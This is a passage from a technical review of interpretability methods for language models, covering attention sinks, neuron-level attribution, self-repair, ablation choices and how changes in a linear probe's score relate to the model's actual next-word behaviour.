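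*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that the effect of removing the special token depends on training. If a model always had this token first in its training inputs, removing it afterwards eliminated the sink. If the model was trained without the token, a slightly weaker sink formed at whatever word came first. Researchers should therefore look for sinks in the attention weights of the model they are studying. Unusually large activations are not a reliable sign of a sink. Sun and colleagues trained a model with an extra normalisation step, and its sinks were nearly as common as usual even though its largest activations were about seven times smaller.

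The first token can also distort a probe's score. The probe gives it the same score in every prompt, so including it in a mean adds that constant divided by the number of tokens. The pooled score then depends on the length of the text as well as its content.

### Neurons that steer attention

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for neurons that turn heads on and off by controlling how much they attend to the first token. Such a neuron writes a vector that changes the query at its own token. If the new query matches the first token's key more closely, the head attends more to the first token and copies less from the others. To find candidates, the researchers scored each pair of neuron and head from the weights alone:

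h = (W v) · k₁

Here v is the neuron's output vector scaled to length one, W is the matrix that computes the head's queries, and k₁ is the first token's key. A positive score suggests that the neuron makes the head less active when the neuron's activation is positive, and a negative score suggests that it makes the head more active.

Researchers tested the top-scoring neuron in layer 4 for one head in layer 5 by removing the neuron's output from that head's input at a single token. Where the neuron had been active, the head's attention to the first token fell and the size of the head's output rose, as the score predicted. They give five more examples. The experiment shows that a single neuron can control a head, but they measured only the head's attention and output size, so it's unclear how much this affects the model's predictions or a probe's output.

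Later work suggests that strong examples are rare. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, computed a similar score for the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B. Only four neurons passed their threshold for switching heads off, not counting some they had already classified by their effect on next-word predictions, and none passed the threshold for switching heads on. The threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.71, which is very strict because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.016. Many neurons may have weaker effects on attention, and together they could matter more. OLMo's activations can also be negative, so the same neuron could weaken a head on one text and strengthen it on another.

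Neurons that affect what an attention head copies are difficult to place on a heat map. Suppose a neuron fires at "sharply" and inhibits a head that would otherwise copy information there from "Wall". Suppressing the neuron lets the head copy that information, which changes the probe's score at "sharply". The neuron fires at the same token where the probe reads, but the information comes from "Wall". Neither the effect table nor an attribution score computed with fixed attention would show that source.

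### Explaining where a head attends

Kamath and colleagues developed a method for attributing attention itself. Before the softmax, a head's match score between token q and an earlier token k is approximately

S(q, k) = x(q)ᵀ W x(k)

where x is the residual stream, after normalisation, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The researchers write each residual stream as a sum of learned features plus a bias and an error term. Multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features:

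a(f, q) a(g, k) v(f)ᵀ W v(g)

Here a(f, q) is the activation of feature f at token q, and v(f) is the vector that represents f. The terms add up to the match score, so the researchers can rank the pairs by how much they contribute. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow in the attribution graph. This shows which heads need explaining.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". A graph with fixed attention shows only that the model copied the name from the earlier "Sally". The pairwise terms suggest that it attended there because the important heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally", leaving the copied content unchanged, the model predicted generic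 aunts' names instead. They had to do this in 3% to 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many.

A second example shows how attention can determine the answer. Haiku outputs "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another attends to it when the colour doesn't fit, but both carry fairly similar information from that token. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads redirected their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A method that held attention fixed would attribute the answer to the features at "banana" and miss the comparison between the colour and the fruit.

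The method explains match scores but not the final attention weights, which also depend on the scores of competing tokens. A head may attend to one word because another word's score is unusually low, and the researchers have to find such cases by hand. In models with rotary position embeddings, the matrix W also depends on the distance between the tokens, so the features don't fully explain the score. The method requires learned features for every layer, and errors in these features hid part of the mechanism in some examples.

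Arora and colleagues note that they haven't yet applied this approach to MLP neurons. In principle, a neuron's output vector could replace a feature's, though the residual stream also contains the token embedding and the outputs of attention heads, which would need their own terms. Judging by the formula, a neuron's separate effects at different firing positions also may not sum to its combined effect. Suppose the same neuron fires at both q and k, and its output at the two tokens accounts for the whole match score of 6. Suppressing it at either token alone lowers the score to 0, a change of -6. Suppressing it at both also changes the score by -6, but the separate effects sum to -12.

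## Whether attribution scores predict the effect of suppression

An attribution score predicts how suppressing a neuron will change the probe's output, and a researcher can check the prediction by suppressing the neuron. The score for one token may differ from the effect of suppressing the neuron at that token. Even if the score is right for every token, the scores may not add up to the effect of suppressing the neuron at all of them at once.

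### When one firing can stand in for another

Suppose a probe's output is the smaller of 1 and a + b, where a and b are a neuron's activations at two tokens. If both activations are 1, the output is 1. Suppressing the neuron at only one token lowers the sum to 1, which leaves the output unchanged. Suppressing it at both tokens lowers the output to 0.

The gradient is also zero here, because a small decrease in either activation leaves the sum well above 1. A gradient score therefore correctly predicts that suppressing the neuron at either token alone has no effect, but it does not reflect the effect of suppressing the neuron at both.

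Integrated gradients gives a different answer if it lowers both activations together from 1 to 0. The gradient is 0 on the first half of this path and 1 on the second half, so it averages 0.5 and each token gets half of the total change.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, also give each token half. To compute them, a researcher switches the firings off in every possible order and averages the change each one causes. In either order, switching off the first firing changes nothing, and switching off the second changes the output by -1.

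| Method | Change assigned to token 1 | Change assigned to token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing one token at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at full activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | -0.5 | -0.5 | -1 |
| Shapley values | -0.5 | -0.5 | -1 |

Suppressing both tokens changes the output by -1, so only the last two methods give the right total. But no suppression in this example changes the output by -0.5. That figure is a share of a joint effect, which different rules can divide differently. If the activations are 1 and 3, Shapley values still give each token half, because the neuron firing on either token alone keeps the output at 1. Integrated gradients gives them a quarter and three quarters, in proportion to their activations.

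The path also affects whether integrated gradients estimates a single-token effect or a share of the sequence-level effect. If the path lowers only a and keeps b at 1, the gradient is zero throughout and the score is 0, which matches the effect of suppressing the neuron at that token alone.

In the earlier example of a later neuron with a threshold, the error went the other way, and the two separate effects of -0.6 added up to twice the real change. A researcher can measure the discrepancy as

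J = D - Σ E(i)

where D is the effect of suppressing the neuron at every token and E(i) is the effect of suppressing it at token i only, both on the same output. J is -1 in the saturated example and +0.6 in the threshold example. It takes one model run per firing position plus one for D. Exact Shapley values take far more, since ten firing positions already have 1,024 possible combinations.

### When suppression moves attention

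An attribution score can also be wrong about a single token. In the four-token example, where the attention weights stayed fixed, suppressing the neuron changed the probe's score at token 3 by +1.2. Suppose suppressing the neuron also lowers token 3's attention to token 2 from 0.5 to 0.1, with the rest going to token 1.

After suppression, the component is 0.8 at token 2 and 0 at token 1, so the weighted average is 0.08. The head subtracts 0.16, and the score becomes 3.2 - 0.16 - 1 = 2.04. The score was 0.2 in the ordinary run, so the change is +1.84. The extra 0.64 comes from the head now attending mostly to token 1, where the component is 0.

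An ordinary gradient, which includes the effect on attention, does worse in this case. For the weight to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, the match score for token 2 has to fall by about 2.2. The softmax is steepest at a weight of 0.5, where the weight changes by 0.25 per unit of match score. If the match score depends linearly on the neuron's activation, a straight-line estimate lowers the weight by 0.55, to an impossible −0.05, and predicts a change of about +3.4 in the probe's score.

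The gradient underestimates the effect when attention is saturated. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and one has a match score 7 higher than the other. That token gets 99.9% of the attention, and the softmax is almost flat there. If an intervention lowers that token's score by 10, its attention weight falls to about 5%, whereas the gradient predicts a fall of only one percentage point.

*AtP* (2024) reports that saturated attention can cause attribution patching to miss components. Attribution patching multiplies the difference in a component's activation between two prompts by a gradient. The researchers tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, treating each neuron at each token as a separate node. Their experiments are therefore close to token-level suppression, although they replaced activations with those from another prompt and measured the probability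 of the next word.

They fix this by recomputing the softmax with the new query or key and using the gradient only for the steps after it. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two ordinary model runs. Haklay and colleagues later used the same idea for edges between tokens. RelP avoids the problem of the flat softmax by leaving out changes in attention, which is why it would predict +1.2 in the four-token example.

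The remedy corrects only the scores of queries and keys. Attribution patching still estimates a neuron's effect with the ordinary gradient, even when the neuron changes the key that a later head uses.

### When opposite paths nearly cancel

The second failure that *AtP* describes affects neurons directly. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 through its direct path and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 - 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

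The researchers' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then combines the estimates:

score = (1 / (L - 1)) Σ |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|

where L is the number of layers. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 10. Blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The score is (10 + 0 + 1) / 11 = 1. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence of these numbers, but the neuron no longer ranks near the bottom.

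On a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the Pythia-12B neurons that attribution patching had most underestimated. For two of the three neurons the researchers highlighted, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as one would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect. GradDrop's benefit shrank when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because paths that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. They recommend plain attribution patching for neurons scored over a set of prompts.

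GradDrop is also less useful for drawing a graph, because it averages absolute values and so its scores don't show whether a neuron raises or lowers the output. The experiments tested only whether the methods rank the most influential components near the top, not whether the scores match the sizes of the effects. They therefore support using attribution to choose which neurons to suppress, but not reporting the scores as effect sizes.

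A researcher who suppresses only the highest-ranked neurons will find the ones that attribution overrated but miss the ones it underrated. To limit that risk, *AtP* proposes intervening on random sets of components. For each component, the researcher compares the average effect of the sets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the largest effect the ranking has missed.

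The test assumes that effects roughly add up. In the saturated example, if each firing enters a set with probability p, the method estimates the effect of either firing as -p. The true single-token effect is 0, so the estimate is nearly correct when p is small. When p is one half, the estimate equals the Shapley value.

### Components that take over

Suppressing one component can also cause later ones to take over its function, which researchers call self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, in which three attention heads copy the correct name to the output. The correct name's logit normally exceeds the wrong name's by 2.57, and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage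 as the sum of their separate effects.

Suppressing one head at a time underestimates both main and backup heads. Backups replace a main head when it is suppressed, but they do little while it is intact. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-suppression effect as a component that does nothing. A score based only on these three quantities, measured in the intact model, would be the same for both.

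Their method compares two states of the model. Let S be the set of main components and u a possible backup. The score is

growth(u) = size of u's effect with S removed - size of u's effect with S intact

The size is based on the changes in all the next-word logits, each weighted by the probability the ordinary model assigns to that word. A component that matters equally in both states scores zero, and a backup component scores high.

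This ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941. The best score computed on the intact model, a version of attribution patching with GradDrop, reached 0.665. To check that the result depended on which heads they removed, the researchers removed other sets of three heads in place of the three main ones, choosing sets that caused similar damage at similar depths. The AUROC fell to about 0.40.

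Gradients were adequate when the researchers calculated attribution scores with and without the main heads and took the difference, which gave an AUROC of 0.938. Scores from the intact model alone had failed mainly because the backups were still dormant.

The method requires the researcher to already know the main components, and its detailed test was on attention heads in one well-studied task. But the same comparison applies to the positions where a single neuron fires. In the saturated example, each firing is a backup for the other, because suppressing either one has no effect while the other is active and changes the output by 1 once the other is off.

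Fewer components can contribute to self-repair when researchers measure a neuron's effect on a probe instead of on the next word, because only components between the neuron and the probe can change the probe's output. Whether to include self-repair in the measurement depends on the question. An engineer who plans to delete a neuron needs the effect after compensation, which ordinary suppression measures. Someone who wants to know what the neuron contributed in the intact model may need to hold later components at their original values.

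### Effects through normalisation

Normalisation can compensate for a suppressed component even when no later neuron or head responds. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, 3 and 4, so its length is 5. In this simplified model, normalisation divides by the length, and the output is the first coordinate of the result, 0.6. Suppressing a neuron that contributed 1 to the first coordinate leaves (2, 4), which has length 4.47, so the output falls to 0.447. The drop is 0.153, whereas a score that held the divisor at 5 would predict 0.2. Dividing by the smaller length amplifies what remains, which offsets about a quarter of the predicted drop.

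*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports this effect in a real model. The researchers removed a head from the last attention layer of Pythia-160M. Because the model's attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, only the final normalisation could respond to the removal, and it partly restored the output.

A neuron can also act almost entirely through the divisor. If another neuron supplies the whole second coordinate in the example, suppressing that neuron leaves (3, 0) and raises the output from 0.6 to 1. The predicted change with the divisor fixed is zero, because the output then depends only on the first coordinate.

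Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found such neurons in the final layers of several models with up to 7 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, they replaced the activation of each of six of these neurons with its average and measured the change in next-word loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the test with the normalisation divisor held fixed. This made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for the six, and in some cases nearly all of it.

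These neurons write along directions that the model's output matrix maps to almost zero. They lengthen the residual stream, so normalisation shrinks all the logits and the model becomes less confident, usually without changing its top prediction. RelP holds the normalisation divisor fixed, so it would give these neurons scores close to zero.

A neuron in the probe's own layer can't affect a linear probe by changing a normalisation divisor if the probe reads the residual stream directly, but it can if the researcher normalises the activations before applying the probe. Neurons in earlier layers can affect any probe this way, because the model normalises its residual stream before each attention and MLP block.

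### What replaces the neuron's activation

The measured effect also depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation, so a score can match the effect of one kind of suppression and not another. Activation times gradient estimates the effect of replacing the activation with zero. To estimate the effect of any other replacement value, a researcher multiplies the gradient by that value minus the actual activation.

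*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why replacing a component's activation can damage the output. The replacement deletes the information that the component carried about the text, and only the damage from this deletion reflects what the component was contributing. The replacement can also insert false information, for example by making later layers process the text as if it were a different one, or by producing a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

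Replacing a component's value with its mean is often less disruptive than setting it to zero. Resampling replaces it with the component's value from another, randomly chosen text. That value is realistic, but it can conflict with the rest of what the model has computed about the current text. Taking the value from a counterfactual prompt, which differs from the current text only in the relevant detail, reduces this conflict but requires a suitable counterfactual for every text.

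Optimal ablation chooses the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average over a set of texts. Li and Janson started from the mean and adjusted it by gradient descent. They compared the methods on GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP blocks, using the indirect-object task. For each method, the table gives the optimal-ablation effect as a share of that method's effect for the median component, and the correlation between the method's ranking of components and the ranking from counterfactual prompts.

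| Replacement | Optimal effect as a share of this effect | Rank correlation with counterfactual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled value | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing did about nine times as much damage as substituting the best constant. Both remove all information about the text, so Li and Janson attribute the difference to false information introduced by zeroing. Zeroing may be milder for a single neuron, whose activation is often close to zero, so these ratios may not hold for neurons.

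The replacement value also determines where a token-level effect appears. In the four-token example, the neuron's activations are 0, 2, 0 and 1. The table shows how the probe's scores change under four replacements, with attention fixed. The resampled activations come from an invented second text.

| Replacement | New activations | Changes in the four scores | Change in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
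| Zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, -1.2, +1.2, +0.6 | +0.15 |
| Mean over this text | 0.75 at every token | -0.45, -1.65, +0.75, +0.15 | -0.30 |
| Resampled from another text | 2, 0, 1, 0 | -1.2, -3.6, +0.6, 0 | -1.05 |
| Best constant for this text | 0.25 at every token | -0.15, -1.35, +1.05, +0.45 | 0 |

The largest change, -3.6 at token 2, comes mostly from an activation of 2 taken from the second text at token 1, where the neuron had been inactive. A heat map of these changes would partly reflect the second text. A single resampled text is therefore a poor basis for a token map, although averaging over many reduces the influence of any one.

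The best constant minimises the sum of the squared changes in the four scores. It brings the mean change to zero, so a researcher who fitted it to this one text would conclude that the neuron has no sequence-level effect. Li and Janson avoid this by fitting one constant to a whole set of texts. If the effect is linear and equally strong at every token, the best constant is the mean activation, so fitting a constant differs from using the mean only when the effect is nonlinear or varies between tokens.

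### Different lists that pass the same test

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* shows how far a neuron ranking can depend on details of the scoring method. In its study of verb agreement, the paper uses RelP to score neurons in Pythia-1B on 400 pairs of sentences. The main version stops the gradient from passing through the other MLP blocks, so it scores direct effects. The other version lets the gradient pass and scores total effects.

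The two versions shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. Chance alone would produce an overlap of fewer than ten in the longer lists, so the two rankings are related, but most neurons ranked below the top 50 appear in only one of the longer lists. A neuron that works mainly by exciting later neurons ranks high only in the second version.

Other choices mattered less. Replacing each neuron's full activation with the difference in its activation between the paired sentences gave the same order for the top 50 neurons and kept 944 of the top 1,024. The top 50 from integrated gradients included 44 of the main version's top 50.

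Despite their differences, both lists of 1,024 controlled the model's behaviour almost completely when the researchers combined each with the relevant attention heads. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* measures this control with two tests. Let G be the model's average preference for the correct verb, as a difference in log-probability, and G′ the same preference in the paired sentences whose subject has the other number. G′ is negative because the verb that was correct is now wrong. Then

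necessity = (G - G with the components at their means) / G

sufficiency = (G - G with the components' values from the paired sentence) / (G - G′)

At the end of training, the main list scored 97.6% on necessity and 98.7% on sufficiency, and the other list scored 94.9% on both. The two lists share about a third of their neurons, yet both pass the test, so a high score for a whole set doesn't show that each neuron in it matters. Many neurons in the tail may contribute little, or one group may be able to replace another.

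For their final circuit, the researchers started from 21 neurons, mostly high-scoring ones plus a few found with another method. They removed three, one at a time, each time choosing the neuron whose removal changed necessity and sufficiency least. The remaining 18 all ranked in the top 35 under both versions of RelP and under integrated gradients. Ten act at the subject and eight at the last token before the verb, with one attention head between them.

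On 192 new sentence pairs, setting the 18 neurons and the head to their mean activations lowered the preference for the correct verb from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Swapping in their values from the paired sentences instead lowered it to -2.29, a sufficiency of 83%. On 80 examples from Wikipedia, necessity was 73% and sufficiency was 82%. The circuit failed when an adverb such as "often" came just before the verb.

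The head alone scored 67% on necessity and 68% on sufficiency. The neurons could still be important, because the ten at the subject act largely through that head. But testing the whole circuit doesn't measure how much each neuron adds, and removing neurons one at a time can discard one that matters only when another is missing. The interventions are therefore stronger evidence for a route from the subject to the verb than for the list of 18.

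### Methods that agree with one another

Agreement between attribution methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because some methods must agree. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, divides a model's output among its inputs by comparing each input with its values in a set of background examples. For a linear probe with score Σ w(k)x(k) + b, let μ(k) be the average background value of input k. Changing that input from μ(k) to x(k) always adds

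w(k) [x(k) - μ(k)]

whatever the other inputs are. Averaging over orders therefore changes nothing, and the SHAP value is this product. The gradient is w(k) everywhere, so integrated gradients and the gradient times the change in input give the same product. The agreement holds only for the probe's own inputs. If the researcher attributes the score to a neuron in an earlier layer, attention and later neurons intervene, and the methods can disagree.

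Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, use the linear case to check their code. They trained probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from 32,768 learned features in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, read at the last token. They also trained a nonlinear probe with 32 hidden units to see whether the methods differ on it. On this probe, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and the simple gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80.

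They then changed one feature at a time and measured the effect on the model's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. For 116 features, they added a fixed amount to the feature's activation at the last token. The table shows how these effects correlate with the attribution scores averaged over 2,000 sentences. The "size" column ignores signs, and the "direction" column includes them.

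| Probe and method | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.256 | -0.054 |
| Linear, probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Nonlinear, SHAP | 0.279 | -0.157 |
| Nonlinear, integrated gradients | 0.278 | -0.046 |
| Nonlinear, simple gradient | 0.197 | -0.031 |

SHAP and integrated gradients weakly predicted the size of suppression's effect but did not predict its direction. The linear probe's plain weights predicted the direction but did not reliably predict the size.

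Attribution scores predicted the direction of effects poorly in part because they were averaged over sentences. In a separate test on 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed set features to zero and compared the effects with scores for the same sentence. With the linear probe, the correlation for direction among features active in the sentence was 0.144, compared with -0.311 for scores averaged over all sentences. The averaged scores were no worse at predicting the size of effects, and they were better with the nonlinear probe.

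The choice of token positions also mattered. When the researchers changed each feature at every token but still scored it only at the last one, the correlation for size with the nonlinear probe fell from 0.279 to 0.210 for SHAP and was no longer statistically significant. A last-token score estimates the effect of changing a feature at the last token only, so comparing it with the effect of changing every token mixes errors in the score with the difference in what the two measure.

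The researchers made 100 pairs of sentences by removing the only emotional word from a review, and 100 more by adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. SHAP scores predicted which features changed, with an AUROC of 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions, which is close to chance.

For a linear probe, setting input k to μ(k) lowers the probe's output by exactly w(k) [x(k) - μ(k)], which is the attribution score by definition. The scores were therefore right about the probe, despite these correlations. They failed to predict the effect on the model's next word, which the probe doesn't compute.

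## What a change in the probe's output shows about the model

When suppressing a neuron lowers a finance probe's score, the experiment shows only that the neuron changes what the probe reads. It would take separate evidence to show that the neuron carries information about finance or that it affects what the model does, such as which word it predicts next. This is true even when the attribution of the score is exact, as it is for the linear film-review probe.

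### How overlap alone can move the score

When a researcher suppresses a neuron at the reading position, the direct change in the score depends only on the neuron's activation a, its output vector v and the probe direction w:

-a (w · v)

Researchers fit w to whatever separates their labelled texts, which can include anything that tends to accompany finance, and the formula has no term for finance itself.

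Suppose the finance texts in the training data were also more formal than the others. In a simplified residual stream with three coordinates, the first records finance, the second formality, and the third determines the next word. The probe direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Three neurons each have an activation of 2 and add that amount to a single coordinate. The table shows the effect of suppressing each neuron.

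| Coordinate the neuron writes to | Probe's score | Record of finance | Next-word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | -1.6 | -2 | 0 |
| Formality | -1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Next word | 0 | 0 | -2 |

The formality neuron changes the finance probe's output three quarters as much as the finance neuron does, although it carries no information about finance. Neither neuron affects the next word the model predicts.

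A neuron's output vector can also overlap with the probe direction by chance, because a layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 14,300 neurons. If their output vectors were random, the largest cosine similarity with any given probe direction would be about 0.06. A neuron with that similarity could still change the probe's score noticeably at a token where its activation is large.

To find out whether a neuron helps the probe tell texts apart, a researcher can compare its activation on the two classes. Let ā₊ and ā₋ be its average activations at the reading positions in texts with and without the property. Its direct contribution to the gap between the two classes' average scores is

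(ā₊ - ā₋) (w · v)

This gap would be zero if the formality neuron had an activation of 2 on every text. Suppressing the neuron would lower every score by 1.2, which could push texts below a fixed threshold but wouldn't change their order. A token map would highlight the neuron as strongly in recipes as in market reports. A nonzero gap is better evidence, but it can still come from formality, just as gender drove much of the output of the classifier that distinguished professors from nurses.

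### Encoded and used information

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, distinguish information a model encodes from information it uses. A probe can read encoded information from the activations. Information is used if altering it changes the model's output. They credit the general distinction to earlier studies and apply it to individual neurons. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of a word's vector in multilingual BERT, not the hidden units of an MLP block.

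The researchers ranked these neurons in three ways for properties such as tense, number and gender. The first ranking used the weights of a linear probe, and the second used a probe that assumes each neuron's values follow a bell curve. The third used no probe and ranked neurons by how much their average values differed between, for example, singular and plural words. The researchers then tested each ranking by training new probes on only the top-ranked neurons, and by altering those neurons in the model to see how its predicted words changed.

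Different rankings did best in the two tests. The bell-curve probe picked the best small sets of neurons for probing, and the ranking made without a probe usually did worse than the other two. But altering the neurons from that ranking was usually the most effective way to change the model's words. The researchers counted a success when a word changed only in the target property, as when "makes" becomes "made". For Spanish number in the last layer, they reached a 40% success rate by altering 80 neurons from the ranking made without a probe, compared with 16% for 140 neurons from the bell-curve ranking.

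This comparison isn't entirely fair. The researchers shifted each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class averages, and the ranking made without a probe selects the neurons with the largest differences. Part of that ranking's advantage may therefore come from larger changes. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear probe's ranking did about as well.

Zeroing neurons revealed much less. In layer 2, the researchers could usually zero about 400 of the 768 neurons without affecting the output. When they zeroed the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender, only 1% of predictions were wrong, and none of those errors changed only the gender. Moving the same 50 neurons towards the other gender produced errors in 49% of predictions, and in 37% only the gender changed. These shifts were large, moving the top neuron by eight times the difference between its averages. They show that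 the output can respond to these neurons, even though the model rarely needs them to predict correctly. So a researcher who suppresses a neuron and sees no change in the next word can't conclude that the model doesn't use what the neuron encodes.

### Probes of whether a model knows an answer

In some cases the probe and the model's behaviour depend on the same components. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, sampled 32 answers to each question from each of eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a logistic probe to predict the share of correct answers from the last layer's activations at the question's last token.

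Their first test was causal tracing, which uses three kinds of run. The clean run processes the ordinary question. The corrupted run replaces the embeddings of the subject's tokens with zeros, so the model doesn't know whom or what the question is about. The restored run repeats the corrupted one but puts back the clean run's vector at one location, meaning one token in one layer. If the answer and the probe depend on the same locations, restoring a location should recover the same share of both:

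(m_restored - m_corrupted) / (m_clean - m_corrupted) = (p_restored - p_corrupted) / (p_clean - p_corrupted)

Here m is the probability of the answer's correct first token and p is the probe's output. Suppose corruption lowers m from 0.8 to 0.2 and p from 0.9 to 0.5. A location that raises m to 0.5, reversing half of its drop, should also reverse half of the drop in p, raising it to 0.7.

In most cases, this rule explained more than 60% of the variation in m between locations. It did significantly better than shuffled locations in 403 of 414 tests, one for each combination of model and question. The important locations for both outputs were mainly the subject's tokens in early layers and the last token in later layers.

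Teplica and colleagues also zeroed one attention or MLP layer at a time and compared the loss of accuracy with the size of the change in the probe's average output. The two matched better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but the median R² was only 0.33. When they zeroed random sets of layers and estimated each layer's effect by regression, the effects on accuracy and on the probe shared between 6% and 53% of their variance. They conclude that the components that affect accuracy and those that affect the probe are largely, but not entirely, the same.

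The finding may not hold for neurons, because one layer can contain some neurons that affect the answer and others that affect only the probe. It also may not hold for other probes. This probe was trained to predict the model's own success, so its output should change when something damages the answer, whereas a toxicity probe has no such link to the next word.

Even here, the effects could have opposite signs at a single token. When Gemma 2 9B was asked who owns Google Street View, restoring the vector at "Google" raised the probe's confidence but pushed the probability of the correct answer, "Google", below its level in the corrupted run. This was common when the answer appeared in the question, possibly because some attention heads suppress copying from the prompt. A token map of the probe's score would show "Google" as evidence that the model knows the answer, even though restoring the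 vector there made the correct answer less likely.

### Tracing a circuit from the probe

A graph that starts from the next word can miss a property that the model detects but doesn't express. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform". The model may predict "removed" next. A graph for "removed" explains why the model predicted that harmless word, but not how it recognised the quotation as toxic.

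They therefore build the graph from a probe's score. As in Anthropic's attribution graphs, the nodes are learned features, and each feature can write to its own layer and later ones. Let d(s) be the vector that a feature writes at layer s for each unit of activation. If the feature is active at token i, each unit of activation contributes directly to the probe's score at token j by

Σₛ w · J(s, i, j) d(s)

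The matrix J(s, i, j) describes how a change at layer s and token i affects the probe's layer at token j, with attention weights and normalisation held fixed. In a next-word graph, the word's output vector replaces w. After finding the features that feed the probe directly, the researchers trace each one back to earlier features in the usual way.

They made probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. Each probe's direction is the difference between the average last-token activations of two classes of text. They placed each probe at the layer where the average score of positive examples rose most steeply. In Gemma 2 2B, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. For 50 prompts per concept, they built one graph from the probe and another from the next word, and suppressed the features that appeared in only one graph or in both. Each cell in the table gives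 the change in the probe's score, followed by the share of prompts on which the model's top next word changed.

| Concept | Ordinary score | Features only in the probe's graph | Features only in the next-word graph | Features in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.52 | -61.24; 0% | -0.70; 100% | -66.02; 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.31 | -40.42; 0% | +0.39; 100% | -27.74; 30% |
| Reasoning | -21.44 | +5.05; 0% | +0.53; 92% | +10.20; 17% |
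| Truthfulness | 41.87 | -12.03; 25% | -0.03; 100% | -38.94; 67% |

For toxicity, suppressing about 190 features found only in the probe's graph removed more than half of the probe's score and never changed the model's top predicted word. Suppressing about 350 features found only in the next-word graph changed the top word on every prompt and barely changed the score. The reasoning probe gave negative scores on these prompts, so its rise of 5.05 is a move towards zero. Truthfulness was the exception, because suppressing the features found only in its probe's graph changed the top word on a quarter of prompts, and most of the score depended on features in both graphs.

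The results for Llama 3.2 1B were less clear. Suppressing features found only in the probe's graph never changed the model's top word either, but the truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate and its score hardly moved. The sentiment score went from -0.47 to +2.40, about five times as far from zero, although Palit and colleagues describe this as a reduction in the score's magnitude. Suppression must have done more than remove a negative signal.

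The toxicity result is good evidence that a probe's score can fall a long way without any change in the top next word, but weaker evidence that the model makes no use of toxicity. The test misses changes in word probabilities that don't alter the ranking, and the model might use the information later in its answer. If some features in the next-word graph lie in layers after the probe, they couldn't have changed its score. The researchers compared the three sets only with one another, not with random features, so some of the word changes may come from general damage to the model.

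The probe graphs also show how hard it is to establish that a component represents the property the probe is meant to detect. One first-layer feature was important for both the toxicity and sentiment probes. The researchers describe it as detecting expletives and slurs in the toxicity data. In the sentiment data, it appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and fired almost equally on positive and negative reviews, so they describe it as detecting the style of film reviews. Because the description changes with the dataset, it is a poor basis for saying what the feature represents.

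One of the most informative features for truthfulness fires on place names. It can help the probe classify false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", but a token map that highlights "Berlin" doesn't show that the feature has detected the error. A researcher would need to check whether "Paris" is also highlighted in the true version.

### Moving the probe without moving the answer

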